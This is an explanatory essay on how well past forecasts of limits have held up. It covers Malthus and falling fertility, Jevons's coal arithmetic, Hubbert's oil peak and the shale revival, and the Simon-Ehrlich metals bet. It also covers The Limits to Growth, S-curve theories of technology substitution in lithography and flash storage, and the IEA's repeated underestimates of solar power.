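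According to Our World in Data, women had about five children on average until the late 1960s. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the figure at 3.31 for 1990 and 2.25 for 2024, close to the 2.1 or so at which a population eventually stops growing. Demographers call the process behind this decline the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, especially among children, and the population grows quickly because families are still large. Then births fall too, and growth slows until it stops. Malthus lived in the first stage, in a country whose population was starting to grow fast, and assumed that stage was permanent.

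In many countries, people had fewer children as they became richer, which is the opposite of what Malthus's theory implies. He thought that better-fed people would marry earlier and have more children, and that the larger population would then undo the gains in prosperity. Rising income can't be the whole explanation for the fall in births, though, because fertility is now dropping quickly among poor and less educated people as well.

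### Has the limit only moved?

People who defend Malthus or Ehrlich often say that technology has postponed the limit without removing it. Crookes himself promised only to "postpone the day of famine", and he was content to leave the next one to his successors. The defenders' reasoning is sound if one grants the premises, as Devereaux agrees.

The reply holds only if population keeps growing, which it probably won't. The United Nations projects that population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and puts the chance of a peak before 2100 at 80%, up from about 30% in 2013. A paper by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and a co-author projects a much earlier peak, of 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). Part of the difference probably comes from the UN's assumption that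 births will recover slightly in many countries where they are now very low. The paper examined more than 200 countries and territories and found no clear sign that fertility had stabilised in any of them.

The UN's projected peak population is about 26% above the 2024 level. If yields keep gaining 45 kilograms a year, they will cover that increase in a little over twenty years, although richer diets will require more grain per person, much of it for animal feed. The stronger version of the defenders' reply is that farmers may be unable to sustain present yields, which would matter even if the population stopped growing. Most nitrogen fertilizer factories make their hydrogen from natural gas or coal, and many of the best harvests depend on groundwater that rain replaces too slowly.

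## Did demand for coal, oil and metals outgrow supply?

Unlike a field, which can be harvested every year, a coal seam can be emptied only once. Forecasts of fuel and metal shortages therefore compare total consumption over time with a fixed stock in the ground. Because that total keeps rising, a crossing looks even harder to avoid than it did with food.

### Jevons and the end of cheap coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons asked how long Britain could keep expanding its industry with cheap coal, which then supplied nearly all of its energy. Reliable figures for national output went back only to 1854. Jevons compared that year with 1861, since both were boom years, found growth of 3.7% a year and used 3.5% in his calculations. At that rate, annual consumption would rise from 83.6 million tons in 1861 to 2,607.5 million in 1961. The total over 110 years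 would be about 100,000 million tons, more than the 83,000 million that the geologist Edward Hull had estimated Britain had within 4,000 feet of the surface.

The arithmetic is worth a closer look because most later depletion forecasts rely on it. If consumption starts at c a year and grows at the rate g, the total after T years is c(eᵍᵀ − 1)/g. Setting this equal to the stock S and solving for T gives the time until the stock runs out:

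T = ln(1 + gS/c) / g

With Jevons's figures, the coal would have lasted about 103 years, compared with almost 1,000 if consumption had stayed at its 1861 level. Because S is inside the logarithm, 50% more coal would have added only about twelve years. Slower growth would have helped much more, since the same coal would have lasted 153 years at 2% a year. Jevons understood this and told his readers that he attached little importance to an exact estimate of the stock.

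The table compares his projection with what British mines produced, in millions of tons.

| Year | Growth at 3.5% a year | Actual output (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1881 | 166 | 154 |
| 1901 | 331 | 219 |
| 1911 | 467 | 272 |
| 1961 | 2,608 | 190 |

Jevons used the middle column to show that such growth had to slow within a century, because deeper mines would make coal expensive. He wrote that Britain's mines were "literally inexhaustible", but he feared expensive fuel and the loss of the country's industrial lead. Two royal commissions still mistook the table for a prediction and faulted him for it. The economist A. W. Flux, who edited the third edition of Jevons's book in 1906, complained about this misreading and noted that growth had already slowed to about 2% a year.

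UK coal output peaked at 292 million tonnes in 1913, according to Our World in Data's *The death of UK coal in five charts* (2019). Growth therefore stopped 48 years after Jevons's book, well within the century he had allowed.

Jevons was also partly right about the cause. As miners worked deeper and thinner seams, the coal they cut per hour fell from about 0.14 tons in 1865 to 0.11 in 1913, according to Resilience's *Jevons’ coal question* (2011). Mine owners raised output by expanding the workforce from 315,000 to 1.13 million, but they were slow to buy machinery, which cut only 8.5% of British coal in 1913. By 1935 German miners produced 23.6% more per hour than British ones. Britain lost its export markets, the navy switched to oil, and British industry grew between the wars without burning more coal. Jevons had expected more efficient engines to increase coal use by making power cheaper,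 an effect now called the Jevons paradox. *Regime destabilisation as the flipside of energy transitions* (Turnheim and Geels, 2012) likewise attributes the industry's long decline to a mixture of technical, economic, political and cultural changes.

Britain lost its industrial lead, as Jevons had predicted, but it became much richer while its coal industry shrank. Jevons had considered petroleum as a substitute and dismissed it because he thought its natural supply was far more limited than coal's.

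### How Hubbert forecast the peak of oil

Ninety years later, M. King Hubbert, a geologist at the oil company Shell, tried to predict when oil output would stop growing. US crude output had grown by 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) pointed out that if such growth continued, ten doublings would raise output from 100 million barrels in 1903 to 100 billion barrels a year, which no finite stock could supply for long.

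1. Estimate the total amount of oil that producers will ever extract. For the United States, Hubbert arrived at 150 billion barrels, of which 130 billion were on land and 20 billion offshore.
2. Plot yearly output against time. Output starts at zero and must return to zero when the oil is gone, and the area under the whole curve equals the total extracted.
3. Extend the known part of the curve so that the area comes out right. Each rectangle on Hubbert's grid represented 25 billion barrels, so six would fit under the curve. Past output had used up a little over two of them.

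These steps leave only a little freedom in the shape of the curve. Old fields decline slowly, so the curve needs a long tail, and the oil counted in the tail can't also go toward a later peak. If the curve is a symmetrical bell, the peak comes when half the oil is gone. In that case the running total follows a logistic curve, with the estimated total as its ceiling, and yearly output is the slope of that curve. Hubbert sketched his 1956 curves by eye and adopted the logistic formula in later work.

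The halfway rule gives nearly the same date as Hubbert's curve, which peaked in about 1965. By the start of 1956 US producers had extracted 52.5 billion barrels, and they were adding 2.42 billion a year. At that rate they would reach 75 billion, half of the total, in a little over nine years.

He then supposed that his estimate was 50 billion barrels too low, an error equal to eight East Texas oil fields. This moved the peak only to about 1970. For the whole world he assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and drew a peak at about 2000, with output two and a half times as high as in 1956. He expected nuclear power to eventually replace fossil fuels.

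Other experts thought the United States had far more oil. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists estimates from the early 1960s of about 400 billion to 1,000 billion barrels, the highest by Vincent McKelvey of the US Geological Survey. Hubbert and McKelvey argued about this into the 1970s, as *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* recounts.

### What happened to oil output

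US oil output peaked in 1970 at 9.6 million barrels a day. It recovered partially when Alaskan oil arrived, but had fallen to about 5 million by 2008. For almost forty years, Hubbert's forecast had been more accurate than the Geological Survey's. Output fell for the reason he had given, which was that companies had already found most of the large fields in the older oil regions.

Hubbert got the exact date partly because he gave two, 1965 and 1970. Under Mullins's 30% rule, the 1970 forecast is a hit, but the 1965 one falls outside the allowed margin by more than two years. The 1965 date followed from Hubbert's own estimate of total recoverable oil. Production also peaked higher than he forecast, at about 3.5 billion barrels a year instead of 3 billion.

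Then shale oil reversed the decline. Shale oil is crude held in rock so dense that it barely flows into an ordinary well. Drillers learned to run wells sideways through the rock and crack it with water and sand at high pressure. US output passed its 1970 record in 2018. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) reported in *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) that output reached a new record of 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025. A month later, its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast 13.9 million for 2026 and 14.3 million for 2027.

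Hubbert estimated that American shales could yield 1,000 billion barrels of oil, but he listed this separately from crude oil. He meant oil shale, a rock that yields oil only when heated. The oil now drilled from cracked shale is ordinary crude, so it counts toward the total under his curve. Americans have extracted roughly 255 billion barrels in all, well above even his higher estimate of that total. The University of Oklahoma geologist Deming concludes that the new oil has falsified Hubbert's theory.

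Hubbert's own paper contained a warning of this. Oil output in Illinois rose after 1905 as prospectors found the fields that surface geology could reveal, then declined for 25 years. In 1937 companies began to explore the state with seismographs, and output reached a second, considerably higher peak in 1940. Hubbert explained the two peaks correctly and expected a third. But his national estimate counted only oil that existing methods could extract. He argued that better recovery methods would come too slowly to move the peak in the next ten or fifteen years. He was right about that, but the same assumption was useless for predicting output in 2025.

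Hubbert's world forecast did worse. Oil output did not peak in 2000, as he had predicted. It passed his predicted peak level by about 1970, and the world has since extracted more than the 1,250 billion barrels he thought it ever would.

Geologists still revived the method. In 1998 Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère wrote in *Scientific American* that world output of conventional oil (oil that flows from ordinary wells) would probably begin to fall before 2010. In 2005 the investment banker Matthew Simmons argued in *Twilight in the Desert* that Saudi Arabia's output was close to its peak. Kenneth Deffeyes, who had worked with Hubbert at Shell, half-seriously predicted that world output would peak on Thanksgiving Day of that year. These forecasts looked good for a while because world crude output barely grew from 2005 to 2008 and the price reached $147 a barrel. Simmons bet the journalist John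 Tierney that oil would average at least $200 a barrel in 2010, but it averaged about $80.

Campbell and Laherrère can still claim to have been partly right. In 2010 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of oil-importing countries, judged that conventional crude output had peaked in 2006 and would not return to that level. Shale, Canadian tar sands and liquids from natural gas have supplied most of the growth in oil output since then. But refineries can use shale oil too, and the lasting shortage that people feared did not follow.

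Oil is scarce again in 2026, this time because of war. The fighting has cut shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas, and exporters around the Persian Gulf have shut wells because they can't ship the oil, as the EIA reports. The agency expects Brent crude, the international benchmark, to average $96 a barrel this year, up from $69 in 2025. In June the IEA expected world consumption to fall by 1.1 million barrels a day this year, according to World Oil's *IEA cuts 2026 oil demand outlook as Hormuz reopening nears* (2026). A forecast from depletion curves that had predicted a shortage for 2026 would still have been wrong about the cause.

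### The bet on metals

If demand outgrows supply, prices should rise, and this can be tested without estimating how much is underground. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon publicly offered to bet that the price of any raw material would fall after inflation, over any period longer than a year. Paul Ehrlich, whose famine forecasts had already failed, accepted with the scientists John Harte and John Holdren. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in 1990 after inflation, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if they cost less.

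World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper after inflation. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, the amount by which the real value of the $1,000 basket had fallen.

Simon based his offer on the theory that scarcity raises prices, and that high prices reward people who find more ore, use less of it or replace it with something else. Some of this happened in the 1980s, when telephone companies began replacing copper wires with glass fibre and drinks makers used aluminium cans instead of tin-plated ones. The price of tin also fell because the cartel supporting it collapsed in 1985, which had little to do with Simon's argument.

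Simon was also lucky with the decade, because the metals were unusually expensive in 1980, after the commodity boom of the 1970s. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later found that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in about 60% of the ten-year periods from 1900 onwards.

That finding doesn't show that metals have steadily become scarcer. If a price climbs by 3% a year for eight years and then drops by 21% in the ninth, it ends where it began and has no long-term trend, but someone who bet on a rise over a few years would win most of the time. Metal prices behave roughly like this, with slow climbs and sudden collapses, so any single decade is weak evidence for either side.

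### *The Limits to Growth*

In 1972, Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the most ambitious depletion forecast, *The Limits to Growth*, for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business people. One of its tables applied Jevons's arithmetic to the known reserves of various minerals. It gave the number of years until each mineral would run out if use stayed constant, if use kept growing at its recent rate, and if use kept growing but reserves were five times as large.

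| Mineral | Constant use | Growing use | Growing use, five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 100 | 31 | 55 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Tin | 17 | 15 | 61 |

Critics have often quoted the middle column as a prediction that copper and oil would run out in the early 1990s. The team offered the column as an illustration of exponential growth and based its conclusions on a computer model called World3. The model linked population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources so that each affected the others, which avoided the mistake of extending two curves separately.

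In the model's "standard run", industry uses up the best resources first. Extracting the rest takes more and more capital, until too little is left to replace worn-out factories. Industrial output falls, food production falls with it, and population declines from about the middle of the twenty-first century. When the team doubled the initial resources, industry grew for longer, and pollution then caused the collapse. Better technology in several areas at once delayed the collapse but did not prevent it before 2100. The runs that avoided it assumed governments would limit both population and industrial growth.

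A group at the University of Sussex soon objected that World3 was too pessimistic about technology. They found that steady improvements of a percent or two a year in finding resources and controlling pollution could put off the collapse indefinitely. The MIT team had let technology improve only in one-off steps while population and industry grew exponentially, which built much of the result into the assumptions.

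In 2008 Graham Turner, of Australia's national science agency, compared the runs with thirty years of data and found that the standard run was closest. In 2021 Gaya Herrington used newer data and found a better fit with two other runs, one with doubled resources and one with very rapid technological progress. Growth stops in both, but only the run with doubled resources ends in a collapse. Her result is weak evidence for those two runs, because the runs are nearly the same until shortly before they turn down. The standard run does now differ from the data, because its industrial output per person starts to fall by about 2015, while actual output per person has kept rising.

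### What counts as recoverable

Most of these forecasts treated the recoverable stock as fixed. Geologists distinguish resources, which are everything in the ground, from reserves, which are the known deposits that companies can extract profitably with current methods and prices. New techniques or higher prices turn resources into reserves. In January 1956 the United States had 30 billion barrels of proved crude reserves. Its producers have since extracted about 200 billion barrels and still have more than 40 billion in reserve. *The Limits to Growth* put the world's copper reserves at 308 million tons. Miners have since extracted about twice that amount, and reserves are now close to a billion tons.

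Reserves can shrink in the same way. Britain has mined about 25,000 million tons of coal since Jevons wrote, so nearly 60,000 million tons of Hull's estimate should remain. The government's energy digest puts economically recoverable coal at about 3,800 million tonnes (DUKES's *Solid Fuels and Derived Gases* (2026) lists underground and surface mines separately). Hull's survey was rough, but most of the missing coal is probably still there. It stopped being worth mining once oil, gas and imported coal were cheaper.

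People who think depletion still matters have a good argument, which Jevons made first. He agreed that a higher price would make more coal workable, but replied that "the high price of coal constitutes the evil of exhaustion". On this view, depletion raises costs long before anything runs out. Oil fits this view fairly well. In the 1960s Middle Eastern crude sold for less than $2 a barrel, or under $20 in today's money. According to the EIA, oil executives surveyed in March 2026 said that new wells in the two largest parts of the Permian Basin, the main US shale region, needed $63 to $69 a barrel to cover their costs. Shale has postponed the shortage without bringing back cheap oil. The argument is weaker for the five metals in Simon's bet, whose prices have no comparable upward trend.

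Defenders of depletion arguments can also point out that when consumption grows exponentially, as Jevons assumed, the time until a resource runs out rises only roughly with the logarithm of the stock. If consumption grows by 2% a year, a fivefold increase in the recoverable stock delays exhaustion by only about 80 years. Ingenuity cannot enlarge a finite stock forever, so any forecast of permanent growth in oil use will eventually be wrong.

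That argument depends on consumption continuing to grow, and forecasters now doubt that it will. World oil demand was about 100 million barrels a day in 2024. According to the energy news agency Argus, the IEA's 2025 outlook has demand peaking at 102 million around 2030 if governments carry out the policies they have announced. If they keep only the policies already in force, demand reaches 113 million by 2050. The oil exporters' group OPEC expects 123 million by then, which is growth of only 0.8% a year. Evans (2026), of the climate news site Carbon Brief, reports that the Hormuz crisis changed the IEA's main scenarios little. The agency added a case in which countries respond by moving away from imported fuel, which it estimates could cut oil demand by more than 4% by 2035, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*. Electric cars and cheap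 solar power may leave much of the world's oil in the ground, as oil and gas left much of Britain's coal.

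## Does a faster-improving technology always overtake the older one?

In forecasters' standard picture, a new technology starts out worse than the old one, improves faster, passes it once and stays ahead. Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, popularised this picture in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). In Foster's account, a technology's performance follows an S-curve as engineers put more effort into it, levelling off near a physical limit. By the time the old technology nears its limit, the new one is on the steep part of its own curve, so the two cross and customers switch.

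In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School replaced the older technology's curve with a curve of what customers need. The new technology has to reach that level, which may be well below what the old one offers. *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) explains that established companies improve their products for their most profitable customers and end up offering more than many others can use.

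Comparing a new technology with the old one can give a very different answer from comparing it with what customers need. Suppose an old disk drive stores 100 units of data, a new, smaller one stores 20, and both improve by 30% a year. The new drive never catches up with the old one. But if ordinary customers need 50 units, and their needs grow by 10% a year, the new drive is good enough for them after about five and a half years. They may then choose it because it is smaller.

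### Do the curves cross only once?

Marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested Foster's account in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005). They followed 14 technologies in four markets: computer storage, printers, monitors and data transmission. For each market they chose the performance measure that mattered most to ordinary buyers, such as dots per square inch for printers, and tracked each technology's score over the years. Few of the technologies followed a single S-curve. Most improved in sudden jumps separated by long flat spells, and the paths of rival technologies often crossed several times or never.

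Crossing dates are hard to estimate when a technology improves in steps. A technology that triples its performance in one jump every ten years has an average growth rate of 0.11 per year. A forecaster who looks at only the last five years will estimate either 0.22 or zero, depending on whether those years include a jump.

Sood and Tellis (2010), in *Demystifying Disruption*, extended the work to 36 technologies in seven markets, going back to 1879 for electric lighting. They also separated three events that the standard picture treats as one. A new technology can overtake the leading one in performance or in sales, and a company selling it can overtake the largest company in the market. Incandescent bulbs, for example, outsold more efficient lamps for decades. By their count, 20 of the 36 technologies overtook the leader in performance. In only eight of those cases did a company selling the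 new technology also overtake the market leader, typically about a decade later. In the other 16 cases, neither happened.

Sood and Tellis conclude that overtaking in performance "is not permanent", which overstates their evidence, since most crossings in their data did last. They found four cases in which the lead changed hands more than once, two in computer memory and two in lighting. In one, lamps using low-pressure gas had fallen behind arc lamps, then improved sharply after almost twenty years of stagnation and regained the lead. They found no case in which a lead in sales or company size changed hands repeatedly.

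The lighting data end around 2000, when LEDs were still far behind. The best LED lamps have since overtaken most of their rivals in efficiency and replaced incandescent bulbs in most shops. Some of the 16 technologies that had not overtaken any rival may also have needed more time.

Christensen's supporters could also object that Sood and Tellis define a technology too broadly. Sood and Tellis count all products that work on the same scientific principle as one technology, so floppy disks and hard disks both belong to magnetic storage. This hides the competition between disk drive sizes that Christensen built his theory on. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) complain more generally in *Disruptive Innovation* that researchers who test the theory rarely engage with its main points.

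Sood and Tellis found that a new technology was more likely to overtake the leader if it was cheaper at launch, but nearly nine in ten new technologies were more expensive. They could calculate performance per dollar only for printers, where they found a single crossing, when inkjet printers passed dot-matrix ones in 1987.

### When the better machine does not sell

Chip makers use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon wafers with light, and a machine that prints finer features can fit more circuits on a chip. *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) covers all ten contests between an old and a new generation of these machines from 1972 to 2009. In every case the new machine could print finer features from the day it went on sale, and customers wanted finer features. On Foster's account, they should have switched quickly each time. In seven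 cases the new machine took between two and eleven years to outsell the old one, and in three it never did.

Adner and Kapoor explain the difference by asking whether the masks and resists that the new machine needs are ready, and how much engineers can still improve the old machine. The two answers together produce four regimes.

| Masks and resists ready? | Room to improve the old machine? | Regime | Years until the new machine outsold the old |
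|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Little | Creative destruction | 2, 2, 4 and 5 |
| Yes | Much | Robust coexistence | 7 |
| No | Little | Resilience illusion | Never, in both cases |
| No | Much | Robust resilience | 11, 11 and never |

One of the eleven-year cases began in 1988, when manufacturers introduced machines that used light with a wavelength of 248 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The existing resists could not absorb enough of this light, and chemists needed years to develop one that could. Meanwhile, users of the older machines, which used 365-nanometre light, sharpened the image by altering the mask, cutting the smallest feature they could print from 500 to 350 nanometres. The newer machines therefore had to be even better before anyone had reason to switch.

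The framework fits the ten cases well, partly because Adner and Kapoor applied it after the outcomes were known. They measured the room to improve an old machine by how much it did improve after its rival arrived. But an old machine that keeps its customers for longer also attracts more investment, so slow switching may have caused some of the improvement. They reply that the industry experts they interviewed agreed on which machines were close to their limits. In the "resilience illusion" regime, the framework predicted that customers would eventually switch to the new machines in a rush, but they bought a third type instead.

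Adner and Kapoor made a forecast that is a better test. In a 2011 draft of the article, they wrote that hydrogen cars would not threaten petrol cars for many years, no matter how soon engineers perfected the fuel cell, because building the network of filling stations would take decades. Fifteen years later, hydrogen cars are still rare.

Electron-beam lithography shows that a technology can have a large lead in performance and still not win the market. According to the engineer Fabian Pease, researchers used focused electron beams to draw lines less than 100 nanometres wide in 1960 and features of 10 nanometres three years later. Optical machines took decades to get that far. But an electron beam draws the pattern line by line, and Adner and Kapoor report that one wafer could take ten hours. The machines became useful for making the masks for optical lithography. Pease's rule of thumb is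 that a new technology must be ten times better than an established one to displace it.

### The limit that kept moving

Foster's forecasting method depends on knowing the old technology's limit. Lithography seemed ideal for this because a simple formula from optics gives the smallest feature that a machine can print:

feature size = k × wavelength / aperture

The aperture measures the size of the lens, and k covers everything else, including the chemistry of the resist. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traced the values experts had used in this formula over the years. Around 1980 they assumed that k was 1, the shortest usable wavelength was about 240 nanometres and the aperture could not exceed about 0.167. These values give a limit of about 1,440 nanometres. The experts expected X-rays or electron beams to replace light before the end of the 1980s.

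The aperture of 0.167 came largely from chip makers' habits, not from a law of physics. A lens with a larger aperture prints finer features, but the image is sharp over a shallower depth, which leaves less margin for focusing error. This depth is 0.5 × wavelength / aperture², so with k equal to 1 the ratio of depth to feature size is 0.5 / aperture. Chip makers wanted a depth at least three times the feature size, which limited the aperture to 0.5 / 3, or 0.167. The mirror-based lenses of the time were also hard to build with a larger aperture.

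Each assumption later proved wrong. Nikon and Canon made much larger glass lenses. Chip makers learned to focus more precisely and accepted a depth of focus no greater than the feature size, which allowed an aperture of 0.5. Better resists and tighter process control reduced k to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. With k and the aperture both at 0.5, the formula gives a limit of 240 nanometres for the same light, a sixth of the earlier figure.

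When Henderson was writing, experts put the limit at about 200 nanometres and so expected optical lithography to end within three or four years. They were wrong again. Manufacturers moved to light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and later put water between the lens and the wafer, which let them print features of around 40 nanometres in a single exposure. Chip makers did not begin mass production with the next kind of light, extreme ultraviolet, until about 2019, and they still use the older kinds for many layers of a chip.

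Henderson argues that engineers who had spent years refining one design came to mistake its current performance for an absolute limit. The formula itself was correct. Such mistakes can be expensive, and IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. They can also go undetected. If companies had stopped investing in optical machines, the machines would have stopped improving and the forecast would have looked correct.

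### Do old technologies improve because they are under threat?

If an old technology improves faster once a rival appears, forecasters who extend its past trend will consistently predict crossings too early. The usual example is the sailing ship. After steamships began to take trade from sailing ships in the nineteenth century, shipbuilders made sailing ships larger, gave them iron and then steel hulls, and fitted machinery that let smaller crews handle the sails. W. H. Ward named this pattern the "sailing ship effect" in 1967. Henderson cites similar accounts of home iceboxes that improved dramatically when electric refrigerators appeared, and of gas lighting that became good enough to nearly bankrupt Edison's electric company.

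Britain's steam tonnage didn't pass its sail tonnage until about 1883, some seventy years after the first commercial steamboats. The economic historian Charles Harley attributed much of the delay to the cost of coal. On a long voyage, a steamship had to give up cargo space to carry its fuel, so steam took over short routes first and the longest ones only after engines had become much more efficient. His explanation doesn't depend on shipbuilders having responded to steam.

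Some researchers doubt the "sailing ship effect", the idea that an older technology improves in response to a newer rival. John Howells re-examined the classic cases in 2002 and concluded that the effect is rare, if it exists. In 2013 Sandro Mendonça argued that the history of sailing ships does not support the idea, because their improvement was not mainly a reaction to steam. Averages can also mislead, because if steamships displace small, slow sailing ships first, the average remaining sailing ship becomes larger and faster even if no one has improved the design.

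The evidence from lithography is better because Adner and Kapoor had the specifications of every major manufacturer's machines and could interview people who had made the decisions. The effect was real in one contest. After Nikon began selling a new generation of machines in 1985, Canon chose to put larger lenses in the old generation, which kept improving for six years.

Work on a newer technology, or delays to it, can also improve the older one. Engineers developing a lithography machine that used 157-nanometre light needed purer lens material, and their research led to better lenses for the existing 193-nanometre machines. The 157-nanometre machine was never widely adopted. Earlier, when resist problems delayed the 193-nanometre machines, the industry moved its research money back to the 248-nanometre generation. In 1991 its planners had expected that generation to print features no smaller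 than 250 nanometres. They revised the limit to 150 in 1997 and to 130 in 1999, and the machines reached 130 in 2001.

Only Canon was defending an old product against a new one. But in all three cases the old machines improved more than planners had expected, so a forecast based on their earlier limits would have been wrong whatever the motive. The third case is the hardest for a forecaster, because the delay in the new machines led to the improvements in the old ones.

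### Flash against disk

In the same 2011 draft, Adner and Kapoor gave flash memory and hard disks as an example of robust coexistence. The example has held up, since flash now dominates in laptops while disks still store most bulk data. Forecasts of when flash would match disks on price have repeatedly been wrong since 2013.

Both prices fall exponentially, so the crossing formula applies to their ratio. That ratio fell from 36.9 in 2013 to 5.8 in 2020, a growth gap of 0.26 a year.

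The table shows how far the jump to about 18.6 by August 2026 moves the crossing date. The last two dates are rough because they come from comparing business drives with consumer ones.

| Assumption | Growth gap per year | Equal prices |
|---|---|---|
| The 2013–2020 trend continues from 2020 | 0.26 | About 2027 |
| The same trend resumes from August 2026 | 0.26 | About 2037 |
| The average trend from 2013 to August 2026 continues | 0.05 | About 2080 |

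If disk prices had not changed, the 6.5-fold rise in the price of a large business flash drive would have undone about seven years of flash's progress in catching up with disk, based on the earlier difference in their rates of improvement. Much of the increase could disappear just as fast if AI companies' demand for flash eases or manufacturers build more factories, so the 2080 crossover date probably exaggerates the delay.

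Flash once seemed to be catching up with disks much faster. SPIE's *FAB Expectations* reported that flash chip density had been doubling every year before about 2008. If the price of flash had halved every year from 2013 and disks had stopped getting cheaper, the two prices would have met in 2018. But disks were getting cheaper too, and denser chips cost more to make, so price falls more slowly than density rises.

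Small flash drives are also already cheaper than hard disks, which a comparison of prices per terabyte doesn't show. Every hard disk needs a motor, a spinning platter and a case, however little it stores, while a small flash drive needs only a chip or two. Suppose a disk costs $40 plus $15 per terabyte and a flash drive costs $8 plus $80 per terabyte. Each extra terabyte of flash then costs more than five times as much, but a flash drive is cheaper for anyone who needs less than about 490 gigabytes. If the price of flash per terabyte triples, that threshold drops to about 140 gigabytes. Many laptop buyers need only a few hundred gigabytes, and flash is also faster and survives being dropped, so laptop makers could switch long before a terabyte of flash cost as little as a terabyte of disk.

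## How often have forecasters predicted a levelling-off too soon?

Forecasts that flash would soon be as cheap as disk failed because a trend did not last. Forecasters also make the opposite mistake and expect growth to level off too soon. Solar power is the best-documented example, because the International Energy Agency (IEA) has projected its growth in nearly every annual outlook since 2002.

### Solar installations

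Auke Hoekstra, an energy researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, compared the International Energy Agency's solar projections with actual installations. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017), every outlook he checked projected that the solar market would hardly grow or would even shrink. Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, describes how the agency raised its starting point each year to match the latest installations, then again drew a nearly flat line from there.

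The table compares four of the IEA's figures with the outcomes, in gigawatts (GW, billions of watts). The first figure comes from the Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*, and the others from ScienceAlert, Evans and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

| Year of projection | IEA figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 294 GW installed in 2030 | Reached at about the end of 2016 |
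| 2016 | 50 GW added a year | 74 GW added in 2016 |
| 2017 | 740 GW installed by 2022 | About 1,200 GW |
| 2018 | 90 GW added a year by 2035 | 605 GW added in 2025 |

The IEA replies that its outlooks contain scenarios, which show what would happen under given policies, and that solar grew because governments strengthened those policies, for example by extending American tax credits in 2016 and raising the European target for renewable energy. But the 2017 figure was a five-year forecast rather than a scenario, and it was still almost 40% too low.

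Koomey also asks why growth would stop at once under policies similar to those that had produced it for a decade. Solar panels become 20 to 25% cheaper with each doubling of total production. The world had about 500 GW of solar in 2018, so adding 100 GW a year for twenty years would have increased the total fivefold and cut the cost of panels by 40 to 50%. Cheaper panels should attract more buyers, yet the projected additions stayed flat. Greenpeace underestimated solar too, according to Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, so dislike of solar power doesn't explain the error.

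### Solar costs

Forecasters who expect solar power to stay expensive will also expect people to build little of it. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections by nine teams of climate and energy modellers of how fast the cost of building solar plants would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, which makes a plant 80% cheaper over a decade, compared with 23% under the average projection.

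Many of the modellers used Wright's law but limited how fast solar could spread and set floors below which its cost could never fall. They did this because a model that always picks the cheapest option, and in which using an option makes it cheaper still, may switch the whole world to solar implausibly fast. Way and colleagues found no evidence for any floor, and real costs have repeatedly fallen below the ones that modellers chose. A 2010 forecast that simply applied Wright's law came far closer to the 2020 cost than any projection by the IEA or the modellers.

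Even optimistic forecasts of solar power have been too cautious. In 2011 the writer and clean-energy investor Ramez Naam published a forecast of solar costs that was more optimistic than any other he had seen. *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap* (Naam, 2020) reports that solar power in 2020 cost less than half of what he had predicted, and less than a quarter of what the IEA had predicted in 2010. For his next forecast, Naam used the IEA's assumption that solar capacity would grow by 16% a year, which would have taken the world from 600 GW at the end of 2019 to 2,400 GW in about 2029. *Trends in PV Applications 2025* (Masson, de l'Epine and colleagues, 2025) puts the total above 2,260 GW at the end of 2024, so the world reached 2,400 GW in early 2025.

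Complaints about pessimistic forecasts can go too far, though. pv magazine's *The future arrived early* describes a review of 40 studies, most of which expected a large solar plant to cost between $160 and $630 per kilowatt in 2050. The reviewers object that the average is already around $500, but that is well inside the range. A newer estimate from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) puts the 2025 average at $667, about the top of the range after adjusting for inflation.

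### Is solar now cheaper than coal and gas?

The newest comparison is in the same IRENA study, *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026). It uses the levelised cost of electricity, which is the cost of building and running a plant over its lifetime divided by the electricity it produces. Large solar plants averaged $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, 89% less than in 2010. About 91% of the new ones were cheaper than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant in the same market.

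Solar power is now cheaper than power from new gas plants in most places, partly because gas power became more expensive. A shortage of turbines roughly doubled the cost of building a gas plant, and power from new plants approached $100 per megawatt-hour in Italy, Germany and Japan. In the United States, where gas is cheap, power from new gas plants cost about $53, while solar power averaged $62.

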